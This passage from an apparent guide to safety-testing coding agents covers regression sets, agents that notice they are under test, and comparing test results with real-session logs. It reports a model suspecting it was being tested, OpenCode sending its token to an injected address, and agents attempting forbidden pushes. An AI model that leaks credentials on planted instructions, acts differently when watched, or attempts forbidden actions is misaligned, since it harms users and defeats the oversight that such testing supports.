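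Repeating 300 runs after every small update may be too much. Teams can instead run a short set of tasks that have caused violations before, and save the full test for a new model or a major change. In *SNARE*, 26 of the 953 scenarios tried on at least three combinations of agent and model caused violations in at least 80% of those combinations. Such scenarios are good candidates for the short set, though passing it is weak evidence that rarer failures are absent.

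### When the agent suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use, and OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. If the model becomes more careful, the test underestimates the risk. It could also become less careful because nothing real seems to be at stake. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, OpenCode sent its token to the planted address and explained that "the target was the configured localhost service, so I complied". It might have acted differently if the address had been a real outside one.

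In three runs of the same experiment, OpenCode saw more obvious clues when it listed the processes running in its container, which included the test program or the gate. Two of those runs were among the five with forbidden attempts, so visible signs of a test don't reliably make an agent careful.

A team can remove many of these clues by using a copy of a real project, giving files and servers plausible names, and running the test program outside the container. It should avoid conspicuous traps such as a file called `admin-token-do-not-use`.

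The team can also compare the test results with ordinary work. Hooks, branch protection and service logs record forbidden actions that the controls blocked, and the session logs give the total number of sessions. Unlike incident reports, these records include sessions where nothing went wrong. If agents attempt forbidden pushes in 2% of real sessions where they have changes to push, but in none of 300 similar test runs, the team shouldn't rely on the test result.
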